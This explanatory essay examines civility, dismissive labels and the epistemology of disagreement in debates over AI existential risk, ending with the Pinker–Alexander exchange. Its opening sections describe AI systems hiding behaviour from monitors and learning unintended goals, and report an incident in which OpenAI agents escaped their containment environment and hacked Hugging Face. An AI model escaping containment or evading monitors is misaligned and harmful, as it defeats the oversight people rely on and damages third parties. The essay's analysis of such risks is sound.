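# Civility and Dismissive Rhetoric in Public Debates about Existential Risk from AI

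## The dispute, the parties and what counts as a good disagreement

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Computer scientists, executives, philosophers and journalists disagree about how large that risk is. Some think it is the world's most urgent problem, and others think it is a fantasy. They have also called each other foolish, dishonest and dangerous, often instead of answering each other's arguments.

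### The claim

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts fear two broad routes to such a catastrophe: people could turn very capable AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. The dispute is mostly about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

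They name three conditions for it. The systems would need abilities that could defeat human control, such as hiding their behaviour from monitors and carrying out long plans. The systems would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's intentions. And people would have to deploy the systems where they could do damage, for instance with access to power grids or cloud computing.

The second condition does not require malice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that nobody intended, and nothing in training had revealed this. The concerned fear that a far more capable system could pursue a wrong goal in the same way, even when people are in its path.

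Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction from AI plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. People in the field often summarise their view as p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe.

### The parties

The concerned are people who think AI poses a substantial existential risk. Their best-known statement is one sentence long. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers. The statement gives no probability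 or date, so people who put the risk at 2 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent can both sign it.

Sceptics think the risk is very small or the case for it is badly made. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarised this view in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He called the discussion "unmoored" from biology, psychology and the history of technology, and complained of a chain of abstract reasoning that takes on "one dubious assumption after another". A sceptic need not oppose safety work or think AI is weak. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The policy writer Dean Ball (2026), in *2023, Or, Why I am Not a Doomer*, expects AI to match and probably exceed most earlier general-purpose technologies, but he denies that some system will change the world merely by existing,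 too fast for people to have any influence.

Present-harms critics hold that talk of extinction draws attention from harms AI already does. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the focus on existential risk "distracts from real negative externalities that we can observe today". An anonymous commenter in *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*, a thread on a forum called SneerClub, listed harms such as the arrest of political dissidents identified by AI, automated weapons that kill civilians, and a factory control system that fails and kills workers, and contrasted them with a "magical superintelligence" that deletes all life on earth. By 2023, the critics and those concerned about extinction had begun to harden into rival camps, in what *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) calls a "nascent, identity-based conflict". Present-harms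 critics overlap with sceptics. The Effective Altruism Forum post, for example, also urges readers to dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence.

### Why the dispute is hard to settle

Most disputes about danger end once the feared events have happened, or failed to happen, often enough for people to count them. Disputes about human extinction cannot be settled this way, and survival so far is only weak evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2040 and another gives 1 per cent. If humanity reaches 2040 unharmed, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 99 to 80, the ratio of the chances they gave to that outcome. A bystander who started out evenly divided between them should then be about 55 per cent confident in the second. A catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1, but perhaps nobody would survive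 to use that evidence.

Forecasts of earlier steps are easier to check. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group concerned about existential risk, expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. If none appears by then, that would be evidence against the group's timing, but much weaker evidence against the claim that such a system would be dangerous whenever it came.

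Estimates of the risk rest on judgement. Axios collected figures ranging from the 99.99 per cent given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, down to the view of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and sceptic, who calls any figure a wild guess and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he also says that anyone who gives such a number is offering a "gut feeling". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

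People also mean different things by doom. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, told the debate host Liron Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that his p(doom) by 2050 was "literally zero". He also gave a 5 per cent chance that by then every human body would have been discarded for a silicon substrate, which many people worried about AI risk would count as doom.

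Large sums depend on the answer. Shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors bid them up to 17 per cent above the offer price. Alex Kantrowitz, in his newsletter Big Technology, points out that warnings from lab employees could lead to pauses that hurt revenue and stock-market listings, and that people can build good careers by speaking out against AI companies. People on both sides therefore have motives that opponents can point to. Kantrowitz says the whistleblowers' career prospects do not invalidate their warnings.

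Each side thinks the other's error could be ruinous. People concerned about AI fear that inaction could lead to an existential catastrophe. On the sceptical side, Vivek Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that the remedies are the danger, because a body with the power to find and stop AI training would sit outside democratic and judicial checks and would go on to ban other technologies. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People who believe the other side's mistake would be irreversible have little patience with that side and can easily come to see courtesy as dispensable.

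### Why the quarrel grew louder in 2026

As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated extinction as a topic the public had dropped. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, puts the turning point in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The same month OpenAI held back its latest model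 on safety grounds, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called on the industry to pace itself. Politicians asked for hearings and pauses, and commentators who had ignored the subject for years joined the debate all at once.

### The label "doomer"

Many of them used the word "doomer", which is older than the AI dispute. Barry Popik, who collects the histories of words, traces its spread to a message board about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to decline. In February 2005 a member there asked others to place the board's best-known posters on a scale of optimists, moderates (there will be serious effects "but we will live") and doomers (it is all over for the human race). By September a mocking Urban Dictionary entry had accused doomers of groupthink and ended, "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add."

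The people it described soon resented it. In Resilience's *The origins of peak oil doomerism* (2006), Toby Hemenway wrote that members of the movement "chafe at the label", though he thought many of them did have an apocalyptic bent. After he suggested that peak oil might bring only unemployment and hardship, hundreds of readers wrote to call him a naïve optimist and a "cornucopian".

According to TechTarget, the word is "more often used as a pejorative than as a self-label" in the AI dispute. Those who object to it say it defines people by a belief they might drop on new evidence. They add that nobody agrees on its meaning, since some reserve it for people with a p(doom) above 80 per cent and others apply it to anyone who worries. Those who keep using it reply that people concerned about AI risk have never settled on a name for themselves, and that "AI safety" also covers many people with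 much milder views. Both complaints seem fair. Sceptics also object to "AI risk denier", a rarer label open to the same criticisms.

### Three things people call incivility

Rudeness of tone is the most visible form of incivility and often the least important. During his debate with Shapira, Narayanan asked whether Shapira was "crazy" to doubt that most of humanity puts p(doom) at zero. Shapira wrote that Narayanan's forecast fell outside the "sane zone". But the two men talked for almost two hours, on subjects from market competition to nanomachines, and Shapira called the debate fun.

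Contempt for persons goes further, because it targets who the opponents are. What Singal calls the "weirdo argument" is the claim that nobody need listen to people worried about AI because some of them have odd habits (polyamory, sex parties, a fondness for very long essays). His own example, a column he criticises by the computer scientist Cal Newport, fits this description only in part, because Newport makes an argument about evidence that someone could answer. He argued that members of the rationalist movement, from which many of the worried come, have always talked about AI in apocalyptic terms, so such talk is no sign that lab insiders have seen new evidence.

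A person can also deny, without using a rude word, that an opponent has any standing to take part. Stephen Messer's *The death of humanity* (2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, includes the line that everyone "selling you that story is selling you something". If that is true of everyone who warns of extinction, a reader has no reason to hear any of them out. The line is an accusation of bad faith, meaning a charge that an opponent does not believe what he says or says it for gain. It is also dismissive rhetoric, which gives a reason to ignore an opponent (he is stupid, or mad, or paid) instead of answering his argument. A moderator on SneerClub shut out an opponent more directly by locking a thread about AI risk, calling it "a worked example of why sneerclub is not debate club". A forum may choose its own purpose, and the person who had asked the question could still ask it elsewhere.

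Incivility, in the strict sense, is insult, mockery or contempt towards a person or a group. Blunt disagreement is none of these. Kantrowitz writes of the percentages that lab employees attach to extinction: "Adding a percentage makes these predictions seem math-based. They are not." He also calls the predictions science fiction for now. He criticizes the claim as harshly as anyone in the dispute, but he insults no one, and he adds that many in Silicon Valley sincerely hold these fears and that it would be unwise to discount them completely.

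### Five checks on the quality of a disagreement

Five questions are more useful than a count of insults for judging the quality of a disagreement, because people can learn a good deal from a rude exchange and nothing of value from a polite one.

1. Does each side state the other's view accurately? The opponent should be able to accept the wording. Dean Ball first attributes to the AI safety community the belief that a superintelligence could "do anything". He then corrects himself: most of them are too clever to say that, and his fairer complaint is that they are far too vague about what it could do. An opponent could recognise the second version and reply to it. (A few lines later Ball is writing about "the AI safetyist mind", so the improvement did not last.)

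2. Does anyone answer the arguments? The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, jokes that he proposed a debate only because the law forbids a duel, and calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He also takes Pinker's four arguments in order and replies to each. The letter does badly on tone and well on this check.

3. Do people revise their views when given reasons? Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, and in 2026 he said publicly that he now saw a near-term danger. Narayanan's "literally zero" rules out any such change. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, a person multiplies his prior odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent is not quite so closed, but it amounts to odds of 9,999 to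 1, and evidence that favoured safety a hundredfold would still leave him at about 99 per cent. People also change their minds under social pressure, so a change counts here only if reasons produced it.

4. Do informed people stay in the conversation? The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement wrote in its preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. For an encouraging case, look at the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hinton was a senior adviser. So was Arvind Narayanan (no relation to the debater is implied), who with Sayash Kapoor wrote "AI as Normal Technology", a leading statement against the view of AI as a new species or a nuclear bomb. Kapoor was in the writing group.

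5. Can a bystander learn what the dispute turns on? The thing to look for is a crux, a belief such that changing it would change one's mind on the main question. Kantrowitz complains that only two opinions were getting through to the public in 2026: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. A reader who hears only those two can pick a side but has no way to test it. The three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set out are more use to him. If one expert doubts that AI systems will ever have the abilities to escape control, and another grants the abilities but trusts the monitoring, he knows what each of them would have to see in order to change his mind.

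## When it is reasonable to discount an opponent: the philosophical arguments

Nobody has time to weigh every opinion, and some deserve no weight. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have argued for decades about how to tell which opinions deserve weight. They tend to use everyday examples. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man remembers the piano in his childhood home being in the living room, while his sister remembers it in the den. She is intelligent and grew up in the same house, so her disagreement gives him a reason to doubt his memory, though it is harder to say how much he should doubt it.

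### Equals who disagree

Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a demanding answer. In his example, two friends watch a horse race. Beforehand, each thinks that if they disagree about the winner, they are equally likely to be mistaken. Elga calls people who see each other this way epistemic peers. One friend then thinks he saw Horse A win, and the other thinks he saw Horse B win. On Elga's equal-weight view, each should be only 50 per cent confident that he is right.

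Elga argues that anything else leads to absurdity. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70 per cent confident in his own verdict whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements he would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude that he was much the better judge. Yet he would have reached that conclusion without seeing a single official result, only by comparing their verdicts and favouring his own wherever they differed.

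David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches much the same view using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who have been right equally often in the past divide the bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other $45. Christensen thinks they should now consider the two figures about equally likely to be right.

He also replies to people who would rather agree to disagree, using the example of two doctors who have studied the same patient. One is 65 per cent confident in diagnosis A, the other is 65 per cent confident in diagnosis B, and the treatment for A is excruciating. The first doctor cannot reasonably say that his colleague's opinion is as well supported as his own, and then order the painful treatment just because A happens to be his own diagnosis. Disputes about AI policy are more like this case than the restaurant case, because governments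 will have to act on somebody's answer.

### Judging an opponent without using the dispute

A person who wants to keep his opinion can deny that his opponent is a peer. The philosopher Richard Foley defended a version of this. When a stranger's opinion conflicts with mine, he wrote, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable", and I need special reasons to keep trusting him. Christensen answers with the example of two watches of the same make and age. If mine shows 4:10 and my friend's shows 4:20, the mismatch is equally good evidence that hers is fast and that mine is slow.

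Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, turns this into a rule, the independence principle, under which people should assess the credentials of everyone involved "in a way that's independent of one's own initial reasoning about the matter". The diner who got $43 may not argue that his friend must be wrong because she said $45 and the share is $43. He would be relying on the calculation that her answer gives him reason to doubt.

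The principle allows people to discount an opponent in many cases. At a school music contest, a listener thinks Kirsten played far better than Aksel, while the man beside him, who is Aksel's father, thinks the reverse. The listener can keep his opinion because he knew before the contest that parents overrate their children. Or suppose the friend at the restaurant says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can dismiss her answer because he has checked his own against a rule far more reliable than mental arithmetic (no share exceeds the total), and she evidently has not.

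Elga treats outlandish answers a little differently. Before he and a friend do a sum, a person can ask who would probably be right if he found the friend's answer insane. Usually he would expect to be right himself. But if the friend also finds his answer insane, and each has had to concede in about half of such cases before, the two reactions cancel out. Similarly, when Liron Shapira and Prakash Narayanan questioned each other's sanity in their debate about AI, an onlooker learned nothing from it about which of them was right.

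A fair ground for discounting someone has to be independent of the dispute, and it also has to predict error. The "weirdo argument" that Jesse Singal criticises meets the first condition, since anyone can establish that a man is polyamorous without taking a view on AI, but it comes with no evidence that polyamorists reason worse about AI than other people do.

### Opinions that come in clusters

The equal-weight view seems far too demanding, because intelligent, informed people disagree about nearly everything in politics and would apparently all have to suspend judgement. Elga replies that real opponents are seldom peers in his sense. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and have also discussed whether people have souls, how much rights matter in ethics and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these related questions,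 so even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to get it wrong. She can still consider Beth thoughtful, quick and well informed.

An obvious objection is that Ann is marking Beth down for opinions that are themselves in dispute. Elga answers that if Ann set aside everything connected with abortion, she would have no definite view left of Beth's judgement on such matters, and so the equal-weight view would not settle how much weight to give Beth's opinion. This is unsatisfying as a guide to conduct, because it means that people who disagree about everything owe each other less deference than people who disagree about one thing. Elga does insist that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

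The dispute about extinction risk from AI looks more like a dispute about abortion than one about arithmetic. A sceptic's view of the risk is usually connected to his views on what intelligence is, how fast laboratories can improve it and how much to trust a long chain of abstract reasoning. He may therefore reasonably give a concerned person's p(doom) less weight than his own, and she may do the same to his. But this only justifies discounting the other's judgement on this subject, and gives neither of them grounds for calling the other stupid.

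Christensen adds a reason for modesty that applies to whole camps. A single opponent might be drunk, tired or joking, but he quotes the philosopher Maja Spener's remark that it would be ridiculous to suppose this of everyone on the other side. The camps also don't divide neatly by general ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, yet LeCun rejects the fears of the other two. Ignorance of neural networks cannot explain their disagreement.

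### Why the evidence still counts

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that on the equal-weight view the original evidence no longer affects what peers should believe once they know each other's opinions. Suppose two peers study evidence that supports a probability of 30 per cent. Both misread it, and one arrives at 70 per cent and the other at 90. They split the difference at 80. On the equal-weight view, 80 per cent is now a reasonable opinion, although neither peer had a reasonable opinion before. Kelly thinks it cannot be that easy to form a rational belief. The example should worry anyone who discusses AI mainly with people who already agree with them, because they may all have misread the evidence in the same way.

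On Kelly's own "total evidence view", the evidence counts, and so do the opinions that informed people form about it. Even someone who has read the evidence correctly cannot ignore everyone else. Kelly imagines a mathematician who correctly proves a famous conjecture. One colleague after another examines the proof carefully and declares it unsound. She should lose some confidence, because she has no way to check from outside her own judgment that she is the one who is right. As more people independently reach the same verdict, their opinions gradually outweigh the evidence. Their agreement counts for less if they learned the verdict from one another.

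The equal-weight view also faces a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does must become less confident in it. Christensen seems happy to accept this. He told the online magazine 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in his position than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and that he suspects he is still a bit more confident than it permits. He has defended the independence principle more firmly. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, Christensen (2011) argues that the principle lacks the bad consequences some critics feared, and that many rival accounts share its remaining difficulties.

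### What a discount is worth in percentage points

Clara puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 per cent, and David puts it at 0.12 per cent. These figures come from two camps of forecasters whom researchers brought together to argue about AI. Suppose Clara accepts David as a peer. The simplest way to split the difference is to take the plain average, (20 + 0.12) / 2, or about 10 per cent. Kelly uses this method when he moves an agnostic at 0.5 and an atheist at 0.1 to 0.3. But the concessions are very unequal, because Clara halves her estimate while David multiplies his by 84.

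Another method takes the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Clara's odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. David's are 0.0012 / 0.9988, or about 0.0012. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173. Converted back into a probability, this is 0.0173 / 1.0173, or about 1.7 per cent. With this method, Clara's odds fall and David's rise by the same factor, roughly 14.

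Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, so Clara can give David less than equal weight by using a weighted average. The natural logarithms of their odds are about −1.386 for her and −6.724 for him. If she gives him a weight of 0.1 and herself 0.9, the result is 0.9 × (−1.386) + 0.1 × (−6.724) = −1.920, which corresponds to odds of about 0.147 and a probability of about 12.8 per cent.

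| Weight Clara gives David | Plain average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a peer) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| 0 (a fool) | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row shows why it is tempting to insult an opponent. Elga rightly concedes at the start of his paper that "there are fakes and fools, who should be ignored". If Clara can put David in that class, their disagreement gives her no reason to revise her view. An opponent can also be discounted courteously. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen had political opponents whom he considered at least as good at evaluating evidence as he was, but he was inclined to think he had some "incommunicable insight" that they lacked. Christensen objects that van Inwagen has no evidence of this insight apart from the disagreement. People would certainly gain by using insults to protect their opinions, but whether they do so is a question for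 psychologists.

Clara cannot tell from the arithmetic which method of averaging is right, what weight David deserves, or whether the two of them mean the same thing by catastrophe. With equal weights, one method gives her 10 per cent and the other 1.7 per cent, a sixfold difference that has nothing to do with her opinion of David. Elga's view does not generally require averaging. Under his formulation, Clara has to answer a question that few people could: how probable would a catastrophe have seemed to her, before she thought the matter through, given that someone like her would arrive at 20 per cent and someone like David at 0.12 per cent?

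### Motive

People also discount opponents because of what they stand to gain. Whether that is fair depends on whether the opponent is giving testimony, which relies on the speaker's word, or an argument, whose premises and steps listeners can examine for themselves.

Kelly compares testimony to litmus paper. When the paper turns red, that is evidence of acid only because it reliably turns red in acid. Similarly, a person's belief is evidence only if it reliably matches the facts. A motive to say something whether or not it is true makes testimony less reliable, and Bayes' rule shows by how much.

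Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An engineer would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it were dangerous and 0.2 if it were not. After she warns, the listener's probability should be (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 per cent. If she profits from alarm and would warn with probability 0.7 even if the system were safe, the listener's probability should be only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.63), or about 11 per cent.

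Her warning is now nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it has not become evidence of safety. Even if she were equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, the listener's estimate would stay at 10 per cent. It is therefore a mistake to argue that the warning is false because she profits from it. Motive can also make testimony stronger. If the engineer would lose her job for giving a warning, she might give it with probability 0.4 when the danger was real and only 0.02 when it was not, and her warning would then raise the listener's estimate from 10 per cent to about 69. All these numbers are invented, and in a real dispute the two sides would disagree about the 0.7.

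The engineer's motive does not weaken an argument that the listener can check, just as bribing a mathematician does not invalidate a correct proof. Her motive gives the listener a reason to check more carefully, particularly for evidence that a speaker with a stake in the outcome might have left out, but the result of that check determines whether the listener should accept the argument.

Logicians use the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for an attack on an argument that points to the arguer's circumstances. Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on such arguments, used the term more strictly, for cases where a person's circumstances conflict with what he says, as when a smoker tells his son not to smoke. He treated the charge of bias as a separate type and held that neither type is always a fallacy. A lawyer may properly ask what a witness stands to gain, because the jury has to decide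 how far to rely on the witness's word.

C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly, without ever refuting him. The name comes from an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who picks up the habit when his father defends a theorem about triangles and his mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. Lewis objected that one has to show that a man is wrong before explaining why he is. Stephen Messer's line that everyone telling the extinction story is selling something skips the first step, and so would a reply that sceptics only say what they say because they own technology shares. The listener at the music contest does not make this mistake, because Aksel's father offered a verdict without an argument, and the listener used a known bias to decide how much that verdict was worth.

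### Incompetence, past errors and lack of time

Some opponents are incompetent, like Elga's example of a weather forecaster who has all the data but is dead drunk. Competence also varies by subject, and Elga notes that a person may be a peer in arithmetic but less than a peer on euthanasia. A critic who believes that engineers write a chatbot's answers by hand does not know how these systems work, and readers can establish that without having any view about extinction. By the same reasoning, a prize for work on neural networks does not make its holder an authority on how governments would respond to a crisis.

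A record of error is often better evidence, if someone has scored it properly. Christensen imagines comparing two forecasters by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 20 per cent for something that never happened incurs a penalty of 0.04, while a forecast of 1 per cent for something that did happen incurs 0.98. A list of someone's past false alarms, or of things a sceptic said AI would never do, is therefore weak evidence without the probabilities they gave.

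Often the real reason people don't answer an opponent is that they lack time or see no prospect of persuading them. Fritz (2020), in *Ethics and Epistemic Hopelessness*, describes a friend, Wes, who thinks all taxation is wrong. After many conversations that cover nearly every argument, they agree to drop the subject. Fritz calls people epistemically hopeless about a truth if they would not come to believe it even with a given amount of further information and a given standard of reasoning. Such people need not be stupid. Fritz imagines a woman from a religious cult that has an explanation ready for every source that contradicts it. She could reason carefully from what the cult taught her and still think the earth is flat. The judgement also depends on the time and information available, since a textbook might persuade someone whom nobody could persuade in thirty seconds.

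To see a person as hopeless on a question is to give up on reasoning with him about it. Fritz says that one can then at most pretend to argue, and that anyone who still wants to change the person's mind will probably try to manage him instead. The two can still sincerely discuss related questions, such as what a claim implies or whether an argument is valid. But by Fritz's definition a person can be hopeless only about something true, so whoever makes this judgement has already assumed that he is right. The judgement may justify ending a conversation, but it cannot justify any extra confidence in one's own view. A researcher too busy to read a critic's argument can still treat the critic's testimony as evidence, weighted by the critic's knowledge and record.

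### Manufactured doubt

Generosity towards opponents becomes a weakness when some of them are not trying to find out the truth. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how the tobacco industry, with help from a few prominent scientists, maintained the impression that experts disagreed about the dangers of smoking. Some of the same scientists later cast doubt on climate change. Such a campaign relies on the public splitting the difference. If a listener gives equal weight to researchers who put the probability of a danger at 95 per cent and hired doubters who put it at 5 per cent, either method of pooling gives her 50 per cent, which seems like a good reason to wait.

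Governments face the same problem. Furman (2016), in *Culpable Ignorance and Suppressed Disagreement in the Context of Evidence-Based Policy*, asks what policy makers should do when scientists disagree, or when outsiders cannot easily tell what most scientists think. Her example is South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki listened to people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed the supply of effective drugs. Bowell (2021), in *Some Limits to Arguing Virtuously*, lists arguing against "denier discourses" as one of three kinds of case in which virtuous argument may reach its limits.

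The independence principle works better here than one might expect. Christensen asks people to give ground only when they have strong positive reasons, independent of the dispute, to think their opponents are well informed and likely to reason well. Having no reason to distrust an opponent is not enough. An institute with no track record and a secret funder gives people no such positive reasons. Kelly's point about independent opinions also helps, because ten experts whom one sponsor picked for their conclusions count for little more than one.

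Unscrupulous people can also exploit the charge of manufacturing doubt by making it against any inconvenient opponent. In the AI dispute, companies face the reverse charge, that they manufacture alarm to sell their products. Oreskes and Conway had the tobacco industry's internal documents as evidence. An accuser who has nothing comparable, and who infers the fraud from the opponent's conclusion, is reasoning like a diner who decides that his friend miscalculated their shares of the bill because she did not get $43, as he did.

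## Accusations of foolishness: the exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In 2018 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a book chapter that fears of extinction from AI rest on a confused idea of intelligence. He was still defending that view in November 2026, in a 52-minute essay replying to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and is one of the most widely read writers concerned about this risk. The two men agree on much, and Pinker has praised Alexander lavishly. Most of their dispute was in writing, so readers can check which of the other's points each man addressed.

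### The chapter and its first critics

In the chapter "Existential Threats" of *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker attributes two mistakes to people who fear a superintelligent machine. One is to confuse intelligence with motivation. He treats intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that humans want to dominate each other because they evolved in competition, whereas engineers design AI systems for a purpose. The other is to imagine that intelligence can solve any problem, when real problem-solvers depend on knowledge of the world that they have to gather slowly. He adds that the disaster scenarios are self-refuting, because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He also warns that false alarms do harm, and that people can attend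 to and worry about only so many disasters.

Pinker's point about goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, a claim by people worried about AI risk that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Pinker infers that an intelligent machine need not want power, while they infer that it need not be kind. They also argue that a machine might seek money, influence and continued operation without any craving to dominate, because these are useful for almost any goal. This argument is called instrumental convergence, and readers have complained for years that Pinker does not address it.

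The chapter's most hostile critic was Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres. In January 2019 Torres attacked the book in the online magazine *Salon* and ended by urging readers to comb it for "perhaps intentionally concealed" errors. Checking a book's citations is a good idea, but the word "intentionally" turns a charge of carelessness into an accusation of bad faith. Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. Coyne introduced the reply by saying that Torres seemed to "have it in for the New Atheists" and that *Salon* was always ready to provide a platform. Readers therefore saw both writers' motives questioned before they reached the disputed citations.

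Some people concerned about existential risk thought Torres had handled the criticism of Pinker badly. A commenter on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Torres's critique excellent on the fallacies people use to dismiss existential risk, and especially valued its tracing of quotations taken out of context. But he found it neither charitable nor warm enough for the public. He believed that Pinker was "(mostly) on our side" and would be open to a more balanced discussion if it "started out on the right foot", and he suggested inviting Pinker onto a friendly podcast. His prediction about the effect of tone was plausible, although he admitted he was guessing.

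A month later, Alexander took a different line in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), arguing that readers should value thinkers for their best ideas and not write them off for their worst. He thought it was a mistake to ask whether one could still respect Pinker, who was not the reader's father or youth pastor but "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for the reader to evaluate. If half of those ideas were false, he added, it was best that they be obviously false, so that readers could reject them quickly.

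This is a good rule for someone with the time and knowledge to evaluate the ideas. It is less useful to someone who has read one book on progress and wants to know whether to worry about AI. That reader will probably take Pinker's word for it, so Pinker's reliability on AI matters. Alexander's later anger had a lot to do with such readers.

### Praise, emails and a "bad epistemic habit"

Relations between the two were warm over the next few years. When the *New York Times* ran a critical article about Alexander in 2021, Pinker defended him on Twitter, writing that a typical essay by Alexander is "deeper, better reasoned, better referenced", more original and wittier than 99 per cent of newspaper opinion pieces (Pinker, 2021).

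In 2022 Pinker and Alexander were on opposite sides of a discussion about scaling, the practice of making language models more capable by enlarging them and training them on more text. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the discussion in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022). In his account, Pinker was on the whole more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, as were the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Both sides could have accepted that description. The participants argued by email, so nobody had to win over an audience in real time.

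Readers were harder on Pinker than Aaronson was. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one admirer of his earlier books was "surprised and saddened" that he had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew such basic concepts as instrumental convergence. Another quoted his remark about imagining that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination" and said he seemed not to have understood the argument. A kinder explanation in the same discussion was that he might not have read about it, since good introductions were scarce. That explanation was more useful than the suggestion that he was unable to understand, because Pinker could have confirmed or refuted it in one sentence.

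Pinker's tone became harsher in 2023. In the passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he said that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Pinker said they had "jumped the shark" when they moved on from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with computers that host trillions of uploaded minds. The blogger who reprinted the passage called it harsh but said his own view was not far off.

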